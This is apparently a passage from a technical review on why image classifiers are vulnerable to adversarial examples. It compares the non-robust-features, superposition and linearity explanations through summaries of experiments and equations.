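Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the altered images might also contain faint traces of robust features. When the target classes are random, robust features start out unrelated to the new labels, but an attack that pushes every image slightly towards its target creates a weak correlation that a new network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. When trained on the images with random targets, it classified real photographs with 23.5% accuracy, so leakage explains part of the 63.3%. When trained on the images with shifted labels, it reached 6.8%, worse than guessing. The result with shifted labels is therefore the stronger evidence, although the new network's accuracy is lower there.

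In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial changes. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the CIFAR-10 training photographs. He kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the real test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this.

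Engstrom and colleagues accepted the description but said it supported their view. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a field "frog", and a second network trained on such labels can learn the same association, which is often correct. If the first network's features were useless on real photographs, the second network would gain nothing useful by learning them. They added that the first network also agreed with the labels on Nakkiran's images, yet the new network trained on those images learned nothing useful.

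The formal definitions are a weaker part of the argument. Goh noted in a separate comment that mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran considered the definition empty because any dataset has features that satisfy it. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged Goh's problem but argued that their experiments rule it out. An attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would do badly on real photographs.

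### Later tests

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They trained networks, without labels, on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. One method was contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's output and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

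With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, images with robust features gave 79% of the accuracy that photographs gave, and those with non-robust features gave 43%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, the figures were 78% and 7%. When the network learned from labels instead, non-robust features gave 65% on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This limits how much we can learn about objects from them, but it does not contradict the original claim, which was only that they predict the class.

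In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-10 to repeat experiments from both sides of the Distill debate. Training on the usual adversarial images gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with shifted labels. With Nakkiran's method, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

They also estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts, and counted an adversarial example as a bug if it hardly affected the copies' average output. When the attack could change each value by up to 1/255, 64% of the successful examples were bugs. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest adversarial changes therefore seem to exploit mainly the quirks of one network, while larger ones use patterns that other networks share. Optimised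 images involve much larger changes than these, so the larger adversarial changes are probably the better guide to them. The measure assumes that a useful feature is one that all the copies learn.

Crawford and colleagues also found that the procedure in the first experiment had not removed the non-robust features. A network trained on the supposedly robust images classified only 2.0% of test photographs correctly under L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a robustly trained network. Most of the successful attacks on the network trained on these images used non-robust features.

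Medical images give similar results. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the relabelling experiment on five datasets. On tissue slides with nine classes, accuracy was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing. They chose the target classes at random, so leakage of the kind Goh found may explain some of this accuracy. They also found that robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue slides from 89% to 76%, but raised it from 25% to 46% on slides with added noise, blur and similar damage. Non-robust features seem to be useful only when images are close to the training data.

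*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that further training on adversarial images with wrong labels hardly reduced a CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy, although the training data also included correctly labelled photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that interference between features that share the same dimensions causes adversarial examples.

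### How the view relates to linearity

The features view explains what the gradient points at, but not why a small step in that direction is enough to fool the network. It defines a non-robust feature as one that a tiny change can reverse, without explaining why such a change can do so. In the linear view, a small step is enough because many tiny changes add up.

The two views also explain transfer in similar ways. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy thought that different networks all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. That classifier's weights reflect which patterns predict the class.

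Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless rejected linearity as a full explanation, noting that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails and that less linear classifiers had not turned out to be more robust. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that robust training made the boundaries between classes around CIFAR-10 photographs flatter as well as more distant. This gives further grounds for doubt, because if linearity alone caused the weakness, one would expect robust training to bend the boundaries more. However, a flat boundary does not prove that the whole network is linear.

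## The view that features sharing the same dimensions cause the patterns

Photographs contain far more kinds of pattern, or features, than a layer has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks represent them by letting many features share the same neurons, and found that small networks that do this are easier to fool. On this view, an attack works by activating many features that are unrelated to the target but stored in directions that overlap with the target's.

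### Features as directions

"Feature" has a narrower meaning here than in the work of Ilyas and colleagues. It is a property of the image, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that a layer represents by a direction in its activations. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which are a point in a space of 512 dimensions. When several features are present, the layer's activations h are the sum of their directions v, each multiplied by the feature's own activation a:

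h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. If every direction has length 1, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

The first term is feature j's own activation. The rest is interference, the false signal from other features. Each other feature contributes its activation times its overlap with feature j, where overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions. The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

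A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. Some of those features must overlap, because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes the scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers.

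### Five features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature activations into fewer numbers and reconstruct the list, with a ReLU at the output. When the features were present in every input, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important features and ignored the rest. When five equally important features were each present 5% of the time, the network stored all five in directions spaced evenly, like the corners of a pentagon.

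Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by 0.309, while non-neighbouring ones are 144° apart and overlap by −0.809. If one feature has an activation of 1, its two neighbours have false readings of 0.309 and the other two have readings of −0.809. The ReLU changes the negative readings to zero, and adding a constant of −0.31 before the ReLU removes the small positive ones too. The network can then detect any single feature without false readings for the other four.

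If a feature is absent but both of its neighbours are present with activations of 1, the absent feature's reading is 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618. Each neighbour's reading is 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, because each reduces the other's reading. After the constant and the ReLU are applied, the absent feature has a reading of 0.31 and the two present features have readings of zero.

A better readout could not correct this mistake, because the two neighbours' directions add up to 0.618 times the direction of the absent feature. The layer's activations are therefore the same as if only that feature were present.

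### Why photographs cause little interference

If each of the five features is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, both neighbours of a given feature are present together in only one input in 400. Storing extra features therefore lowers the training loss more than these rare errors raise it. This is why superposition needs features that are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

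Larger layers have many small overlaps instead of a few large ones. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions and 5,000 features with random directions. Any two features typically overlap by about 0.044, positive or negative. If a photograph activates 50 features at a strength of 1, their contributions to an absent feature mostly cancel, leaving a false reading of around 0.3. Adding a negative constant can remove most errors of that size.

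Sparsity may not be the only reason that networks tolerate overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words each Wikipedia passage contained. Words that often occur together had overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas". This interference is useful as long as inputs follow the usual correlations. They tested only text and artificial data, but features in photographs, such as fur and ears, are also correlated.

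### What an optimiser can do

An optimiser does not have to use combinations of features that occur in photographs. In the layer with 5,000 features, about 2,500 have a positive overlap with any given target, averaging 0.035. Activating all of these at a strength of only 0.1 produces a false reading of

0.1 × 0.035 × 2,500 ≈ 8.8

This is 28 times the interference from the photograph, even though the feature activations have a smaller total L2 size (5 instead of 7.1).

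The argument from superposition is a version of the linear argument, applied to learned features instead of pixels. The calculation has the same form as the pixel-level formula ε · m · n, with small feature activations in place of small pixel changes and overlaps between features in place of weights. In both cases each contribution is negligible, but the optimiser gives them all the same sign, so their total grows with their number.

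This view may also explain why the input gradient of a trained network looks like noise, which the linear view does not explain. Elhage and colleagues compare the weights from the input features of their small networks to one reconstructed feature. Without superposition, the weights are 1 for the feature itself and 0 for all the others. With superposition, the zeros become small positive and negative numbers. Following this gradient therefore changes many unrelated features along with the intended one.

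In the example with 5,000 features, unrelated features would produce most of the increase in the reading. Suppose a program can raise each feature separately, with a limit on the total L2 size of the step. The best step raises each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, so each contributes the square of its overlap to the reading. The target contributes 1 and the 2,500 helpful features contribute about 4.9 in total, which is 83% of the increase. The image would show scraps of many textures and shapes, most of them unconnected with what the unit detects. A real program changes pixels, which usually affect many features at once, so the 83% is only an illustration.

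### Experiments on small networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the link with adversarial examples by attacking their small networks with input changes of up to 10% of the average input's L2 norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to guess how much superposition matters in practice, because other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

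Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further, arguing that superposition may be the main cause. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were present. Sparser features led to more superposition, and more superposition made the networks easier to fool. The correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99 with the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used.

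Vulnerability to a gradient attack also rose, apart from one marked dip where the networks stored features in antipodal pairs (two features in exactly opposite directions). Gorton and Lewis could not fully explain the dip, but suspected that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the number of features.

Varying the sparsity also changes the data, so sparsity itself could affect vulnerability. The second experiment avoids this problem by comparing networks trained on features of the same sparsity. Gorton and Lewis trained one set normally and made another set robust by training it on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. Robust training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, features overlapped twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. However, robust networks were often harder to fool than their level of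 superposition would predict, so robust training must also have changed something else, perhaps how the features were arranged.

Robust training may not remove superposition entirely. In a brief earlier trial, Elhage and colleagues had to use attacks of 80% of the input's L2 norm to eliminate it, far too large to count as a slight change.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations as the sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and robustly trained versions of ResNet-18. For the same number of active directions, reconstruction was more accurate for more robust networks. They took this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer, less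 crowded features should be easier to reconstruct.

They knew of no other explanation, but robust training might make a layer's activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also object that nobody has tested what else might affect the reconstruction error. They describe a contrary result from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which instead estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads across the autoencoder's directions. By that measure, robust training can increase the number of features when a network has capacity to spare for its task.

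Gorton and Lewis also counted the active directions in attacked photographs. In the last stage of ResNet-18, an ordinary photograph activated 126 on average. The number rose to 351 after an attack with many gradient steps, as one would expect if the attack raised many features at once. It rose only to 128 after the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. They compared attacked photographs only with clean ones, so the rise to 351 may partly reflect how an autoencoder responds to any unfamiliar input.

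Gorton and Lewis changed the robustness of ResNet-18 and measured a sign of superposition, because no method existed for manipulating superposition in the network. Their experiment can therefore show that robust training may reduce superposition, but not that superposition makes a real network vulnerable.

### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown features by studying the directions a network uses to compute its class scores, since those directions can be read from the weights. They began with an artificial task in which every input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore check whether an attack had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer.

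Their network compresses the evidence into a small number of dimensions and computes a score for each class from the result. It has no ReLUs, so they could derive the best attack exactly. To move an input from class j to class k, the most effective change is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and wⱼ and wₖ are the two classes' directions. The formula raises the evidence for any class whose direction overlaps with wₖ more than with wⱼ, and lowers it for any class with the opposite pattern. An attack can therefore change the evidence for a third class that has nothing to do with either label.

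Stevinson and colleagues then ran an ordinary gradient attack and compared its changes with the formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, against about 0 for random changes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a network without ReLUs the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. A gradient attack should therefore come close to it whether or not the classes overlap.

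The experiments that removed the overlap are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without also changing the correct answer. With only two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight, though some of the fall may be because a task with more classes is harder. When one class's direction was kept at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

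### Overlaps and transfer

Two networks can have the same number of features per dimension but different overlaps between those features, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other. Stevinson and colleagues proved that if one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the best attacks on the two are identical, because a rotation doesn't change the angles between directions.

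They tested this by varying the correlations in the data and training networks from different random starts. When the evidence for different classes was independent, each network arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

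This view is consistent with the idea that networks make the same mistakes because they learn from similar data. It could also fit the attacks that Nakkiran designed to fool one network but not its copies, since those attacks might exploit overlaps specific to that network. To explain the relabelling experiment, Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from adversarial changes because the changes are combinations of useful features that interfere with each other. No one has directly tested either explanation.

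### Vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, forcing the activations through a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel changes pushed towards each class, and compared this with a prediction from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, which would have matched in any case. When an attack turned a truck into a car, for example, it also pushed towards "ship" and away from "horse", as predicted.

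The table combines their results for attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 2/255.

| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual pushes | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

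The overlaps clearly predict the form of an attack when the layer is narrow. Part of this correlation is expected, because the gradient of each class's score passes back through that class's direction, so classes with similar directions tend to have similar gradients.

The last column is harder to reconcile with the theory. Average overlap fell by four-fifths between the narrowest and widest layers, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the photographs that the network classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 20% correctly afterwards with the narrowest layer and 15% with the widest. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from a general loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures did fall as the layer narrowed. But it also means that overlap between the class directions does not determine how vulnerable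 these networks are. Overlap in earlier layers might, but Stevinson and colleagues did not measure it there.

They also trained transformers without the narrow layer, using weight decay, a penalty on large weights that can make activations vary in fewer directions. With the strongest penalty, 6 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the correlation between predicted and actual pushes was 0.79. With the weakest, it took 29 dimensions to account for the same share, and the correlation was 0.14. Superposition-like effects can therefore appear without a deliberately narrow layer, but they were weak at the lowest penalty, which the other transformer experiments used.

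Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples. Earlier results support the claim that it is not necessary. For example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy easily fooled a logistic regression model, which had no layer where features shared dimensions and could interfere.

### From attacks to images optimised from noise

Gorton and Lewis, like Stevinson and colleagues, started every attack from a photograph or an artificial data point and limited the size of the change. Neither group optimised an image from noise, so the claim that interference produces the static and scattered textures of activation maximisation is an inference from the mechanism. The inference is reasonable because attacks and activation maximisation follow the same gradient, and a search with no limit on the size of the change can activate unrelated features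 much more strongly.

The nearest evidence comes from *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Gorton made feature visualisations for the features the autoencoders separated and for the neurons most similar to them. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into two detectors for single curves and one for the double curve, and the double-curve detector weakened as Gorton required sparser solutions. An optimised image can thus mix several patterns because the neuron it was optimised for helps represent several features.

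These were selected examples, and Gorton did not test whether interference caused any of the noise in the images. A neuron that responds to several things is also not proof of superposition because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the features could all be at right angles to one another without lining up with individual neurons.

A sparse autoencoder could test this view more directly. If interference is the cause, the activations produced by an optimised image should contain many weakly active features that overlap with the target feature but rarely occur together in photographs. Removing those features from the activations should then greatly reduce the unit's response. If the response stayed high, the static would have to come from the target feature's own weights.

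Even a positive result would leave part of the linear argument in place. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues receive feature activations directly, so an attacker can change each feature at will. An attacker on a vision network changes pixels instead, which leaves open why tiny pixel changes can activate so many features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attack exploits interference at every layer, with the false signals from one layer becoming the inputs to the next. But the first layer receives only pixels, so its false signals have to come from many small pixel changes that add up.

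## Whether networks are linear enough, and whether linearity is enough

The linear argument depends on how much an image can change before a linear approximation of the network fails. Researchers have measured this in several ways and reached conflicting conclusions, partly because "linear" can mean three different things.

### Three meanings of "linear"

In the strictest sense of "linear enough", a photograph and its altered copy lie in the same linear region, so the linear prediction is exact. In a looser sense, the line between the two images may cross many regions, but the gradient stays roughly constant along it. In the loosest sense, the gradient may change a great deal, as long as a step in its original direction still raises the activation.

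The actual change in an activation a is

a(x + η) − a(x) = average of η · ∂a/∂x along the straight line from x to x + η

The linear prediction replaces this average with the value at x. In the earlier example of a unit with 150,528 inputs, the predicted rise was 5.9, and a rise of 3 was enough to change the label. In a non-linear network, the average could therefore be just over half the value at x and the attack would still succeed. A one-step adversarial example only needs a direction that keeps raising the output enough on average. The formula ε · m · n predicts the size of the effect correctly only if the gradient also stays roughly constant. The argument holds even if the two images lie in different regions.

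Optimising an image over thousands of steps requires even less linearity, because each gradient only has to be useful for one small step. But almost any function that gradient ascent can climb meets that condition, so it doesn't explain why the result looks like static or why the activation becomes so extreme. Linearity can explain a fooling image only if the gradient at the start predicts much of what the search eventually does.

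### Counting regions along a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the strictest claim with a method that finds every linear region on a straight line between two images. Along the line, the input to each ReLU in the first layer changes at a constant rate. If the input is −1 at one end and 3 at the other, it passes zero a quarter of the way along, and the ReLU switches on there. The method cuts the line at every such point. Within each piece, the layer's output also changes at a constant rate, so the method can repeat the calculation for the next layer and cut the pieces further. It solves for the switching points instead of sampling the line, so only rounding errors can make it miss one.

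Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to copies that the fast gradient sign method had altered enough to change the label, and found that the lines crossed many linear regions. For an ordinary MNIST network, the median line in the attack direction crossed 1.36 times as many regions as a line of the same length in a random direction, although for about a quarter of the images it crossed no more. They concluded that these results falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

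They also recognised that a roughly constant gradient would be enough, so they compared the gradient at each original image with the gradients in the regions along the line. The average error was above 250%.

The region count is weak evidence against the linear view. In the random networks of Bubeck and colleagues, the gradient barely changes during an attack on an ImageNet-sized picture, even though up to 1.3% of the ReLUs can switch. That would be 2,600 switches in a hidden layer of 200,000 units.

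The gradient error is a more serious problem, but it covers the whole gradient, including parts that have no effect on the attack. Suppose a step changes only the first of two pixels, and the gradient goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5). The error is 250%, but the activation rises exactly as predicted. Softmax can also inflate the error if the gradient is taken from the training cost, as in the fast gradient sign method. With two classes, the cost's gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. As that probability rises from 1% to 50%, the gradient becomes 50 times longer, even if the logits are perfectly linear.

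This may reconcile the 250% with the plot by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the logits followed long, nearly straight lines along the attack direction. The plot leaves out softmax and any change in the gradient at right angles to the step. But it covers only one digit and one network, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur averaged over many images.

Both studies used small networks. The region-counting method took seconds on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but more than an hour on large ImageNet networks, mainly because of their max-pooling layers.

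Sotoudeh and Thakur also studied much longer lines, from a black image to a CIFAR-10 photograph, because a method for explaining classifications uses the average gradient along such a line. The lines crossed an average of 2,583 regions in one network and 14,065 in the largest. Estimating the average gradient to within 5% took gradients at about 92 evenly spaced points in the two smaller networks and 223 in the largest, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The gradients of nearby regions must therefore have differed little or their differences must have averaged out, but one gradient was far from enough. A fooling image is also a long way from its starting point, so these lines are a better guide to activation maximisation than the short ones.

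### Measurements on larger networks

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the linear approximation holds in seven modern image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing it. They included ResNet-50, a vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. The researchers moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs in various directions and compared the change in the encoder's output with the linear prediction. They recorded the distance at which the squared length of the change differed from the prediction by about 10%, or the cosine between the actual and predicted changes fell below 0.9.

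The median distance in random directions ranged from 0.05 brightness steps per pixel for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. Rounding in an ordinary image file causes an error of about 0.29 steps, more than the median for every encoder except DINOv2. Even with a tolerance of 50%, six of the seven encoders had medians below one step.

The linear approximation failed sooner in the direction where each encoder was most sensitive. For four encoders, the median distance at which it failed was at or below 0.0066 steps, the smallest change that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested. Beyond that distance, the output moved less than the gradient predicted.

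These results are strong evidence against a constant gradient in large trained networks. They also limit how much the proofs for random networks can explain. The two-layer networks in those proofs stay nearly linear over distances comparable to the size of the image, whereas the encoders stopped being nearly linear at well under 1% of that size. Depth may be part of the reason. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that in residual networks with random weights, the distance over which the network stayed nearly linear was inversely proportional to the number of layers, but after training on CIFAR-10 it was nearly the same at every depth.

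A gradient can still be useful after the approximation has failed by this standard. For instance, the single step that changed GoogLeNet's label altered each pixel by about one brightness level, several times the median distance for the newer classifiers. The encoder measurements also cover the whole output, and a single class score could be either more linear or less linear.

Comparing one-step and multi-step attacks tests the usefulness of the linear approximation more directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 4/255. The network's accuracy was about 95% without an attack. One fast gradient sign step cut it to 38.0%, and an attack that recomputed the gradient over 20 steps cut it to 0.2%. The original gradient was therefore enough to cause roughly 60% of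 the possible errors, and the rest required new gradients.

### Robust networks are more linear

Robust training makes networks more linear near photographs, although it should make them less linear if excessive linearity is what makes them easy to fool. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the same network further on adversarial examples, its accuracy was 61.0% under the one-step attack and 56.9% under the 20-step attack. The network had become harder to fool, and recomputing the gradient now gave an attacker little advantage, as one would expect if the gradient hardly changed.

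They also measured curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. Curvature is zero inside a linear region, so they compared gradients at points far enough apart to cover many regions. Training on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise found that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer linear regions along a line of the same length.

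*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that, over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, two robust models had squared linearity errors about a hundred times smaller than an ordinary model's, so their typical error was about ten times smaller. Some of this reduction may come from flatter functions, since halving every output also halves every error, but it wouldn't change the region counts.

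Curvature can help an attacker by shortening the step needed. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 to change the label, and the gradient has length 1. If the loss is linear, the attacker needs a step of length 1 along the gradient. If the curvature in that direction is 4, a step of length s raises the loss by s + 2s², so a step of 0.5 is enough.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether lower curvature causes robustness by training ordinary networks further with a penalty on changes in the gradient, without using adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 20-step attacks that make changes of up to 8/255.

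| Training | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet, no attack | WideResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Robust training | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The penalty produced most of the benefit of robust training. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, obtained a similar result on ImageNet by penalising the largest gap γ between the loss and its linear prediction. Their ResNet-152 classified 47.0% of photographs correctly under attacks of up to 4/255, compared with 39.7% after standard robust training. They also proved that, for any allowed change η,

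change in loss ≤ |η · ∂J/∂x| + γ

The first term is the linear effect and depends on how steep the loss is. The second depends on how far the loss departs from a straight line. A network is robust if both are small, so a linear network is easier to fool the steeper its loss is.

The reversal therefore doesn't contradict the formula ε · m · n, in which the damage depends on the size of the weights, m. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a network's gradient closely tracked its vulnerability, and that penalising large gradients gave some protection even against attacks with many steps. Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped for networks whose output stays constant around each training image, and a constant function is linear, with zero slope. Their mistake was to suggest that making models more non-linear would make them resistant. A robust classifier does have to be non-linear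 somewhere, but in the regions between the classes rather than close to the photographs.

None of these experiments separates linearity from steepness. Qin and colleagues showed that, under reasonable approximations, a small γ also limits the linear effect for the usual losses. A penalty on non-linearity may therefore work by flattening the network.

### When single-step robust training fails

Robust training with the fast gradient sign method takes little compute, but it works only while the network stays locally linear, because a single step then finds nearly the worst change to the input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked what happens when the network loses this local linearity.

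They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255. They measured linearity by the cosine between the gradient at a photograph and the gradient at a random point within the same limit. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, this cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. Accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under a many-step attack fell from 40.1% to zero. The network had learned to make the gradient at each photograph misleading, which defeated the one-step attack without removing the adversarial examples.

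Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where they could trace the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. Its outputs on an unaltered photograph were mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs were off. Slight noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient completely. Removing this filter raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find any such filter in deep networks.

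A penalty on changes in the gradient's direction prevented the collapse. Shortening the step from 8/255 to 7/255, with training stopped before any collapse, raised accuracy under a strong attack from 36.4% to 45.4%. On ImageNet, ordinary one-step training did not collapse at the limits of 2/255 and 4/255 that earlier studies had used.

Qin and colleagues saw the same failure with one- and two-step training. Accuracy under their strongest attack was zero, and the gap γ was around 10, compared with around 0.1 for networks trained with four or more steps. A gap that large means the networks were far from locally linear, so adversarial examples don't require linearity near a photograph.

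### Does the useful signal grow too?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that linearity in many dimensions isn't enough either. They accepted that the effect of an attack, w · η, grows with the number of pixels, but pointed out that the unit's response to the photograph, w · x, does too. If the weights and pixels keep the same typical values, doubling the number of pixels doubles both, so the attack is no stronger relative to the signal.

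They tested this with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. It classified handwritten 3s and 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then enlarged to 200 by 200, with an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the digits took a change with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, both changes are about 0.16 per pixel, so having 50 times as many pixels gave the attacker no real advantage.

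Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM learns weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Starting from an image in the black class, following the SVM's gradient turns the right half grey and then white, so the result is a genuine member of the white class.

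### Tilted boundaries

Their own explanation is that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second averages 0 for both, with a standard deviation of only 0.001, and doesn't help distinguish dogs from cats. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ misclassifies 0.04% of images, and the average dog is at a distance of 1 from the boundary.

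A second classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂. Its error rate is still 0.08%, because x₂ is nearly always tiny. But the boundary is now 100 times closer to the average dog, which reaches it if x₂ falls by 0.01. Real images almost never have an x₂ that far from the average, because 0.01 is ten standard deviations, so ordinary test images don't reveal the weakness. In a similar calculation by Tanay and Griffin, tilting a boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed the labels of only 0.2% of the data.

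Overfitting can cause the tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, an SVM without regularisation fitted every training image by relying on directions in which the data hardly varied. Barely visible, noise-like changes could then fool the SVM, although it was still linear. On the 3s and 7s, strong regularisation gave weights that looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. As they weakened the regularisation, the weights came to look like random noise.

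This is another possible reason trained weights look like static. The directions in which photographs vary least consist mostly of fine detail, so a search that follows a tilted classifier's gradient would fill the image with fine detail.

Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting also explains adversarial examples in deep networks. This fits well with Nakkiran's finding that a network trained on black and white images became easy to fool once it had memorised wrong labels. It fits less well with the relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network that learned from adversarial changes could then classify real photographs, so at least some of the fine detail must have been useful. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that robust training works by removing the tilt.

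### Replies to the objection

Tanay and Griffin's argument about the growing signal assumes that the weights match the broad shapes in the image, as they did for the enlarged digits. If the signs of the weights vary irregularly, the signal from a photograph grows only as √n, while the effect of the attack still grows as n. The ratio of the attack's effect to the signal therefore grows as √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived this rate and then observed it when they enlarged photographs by copying pixels.

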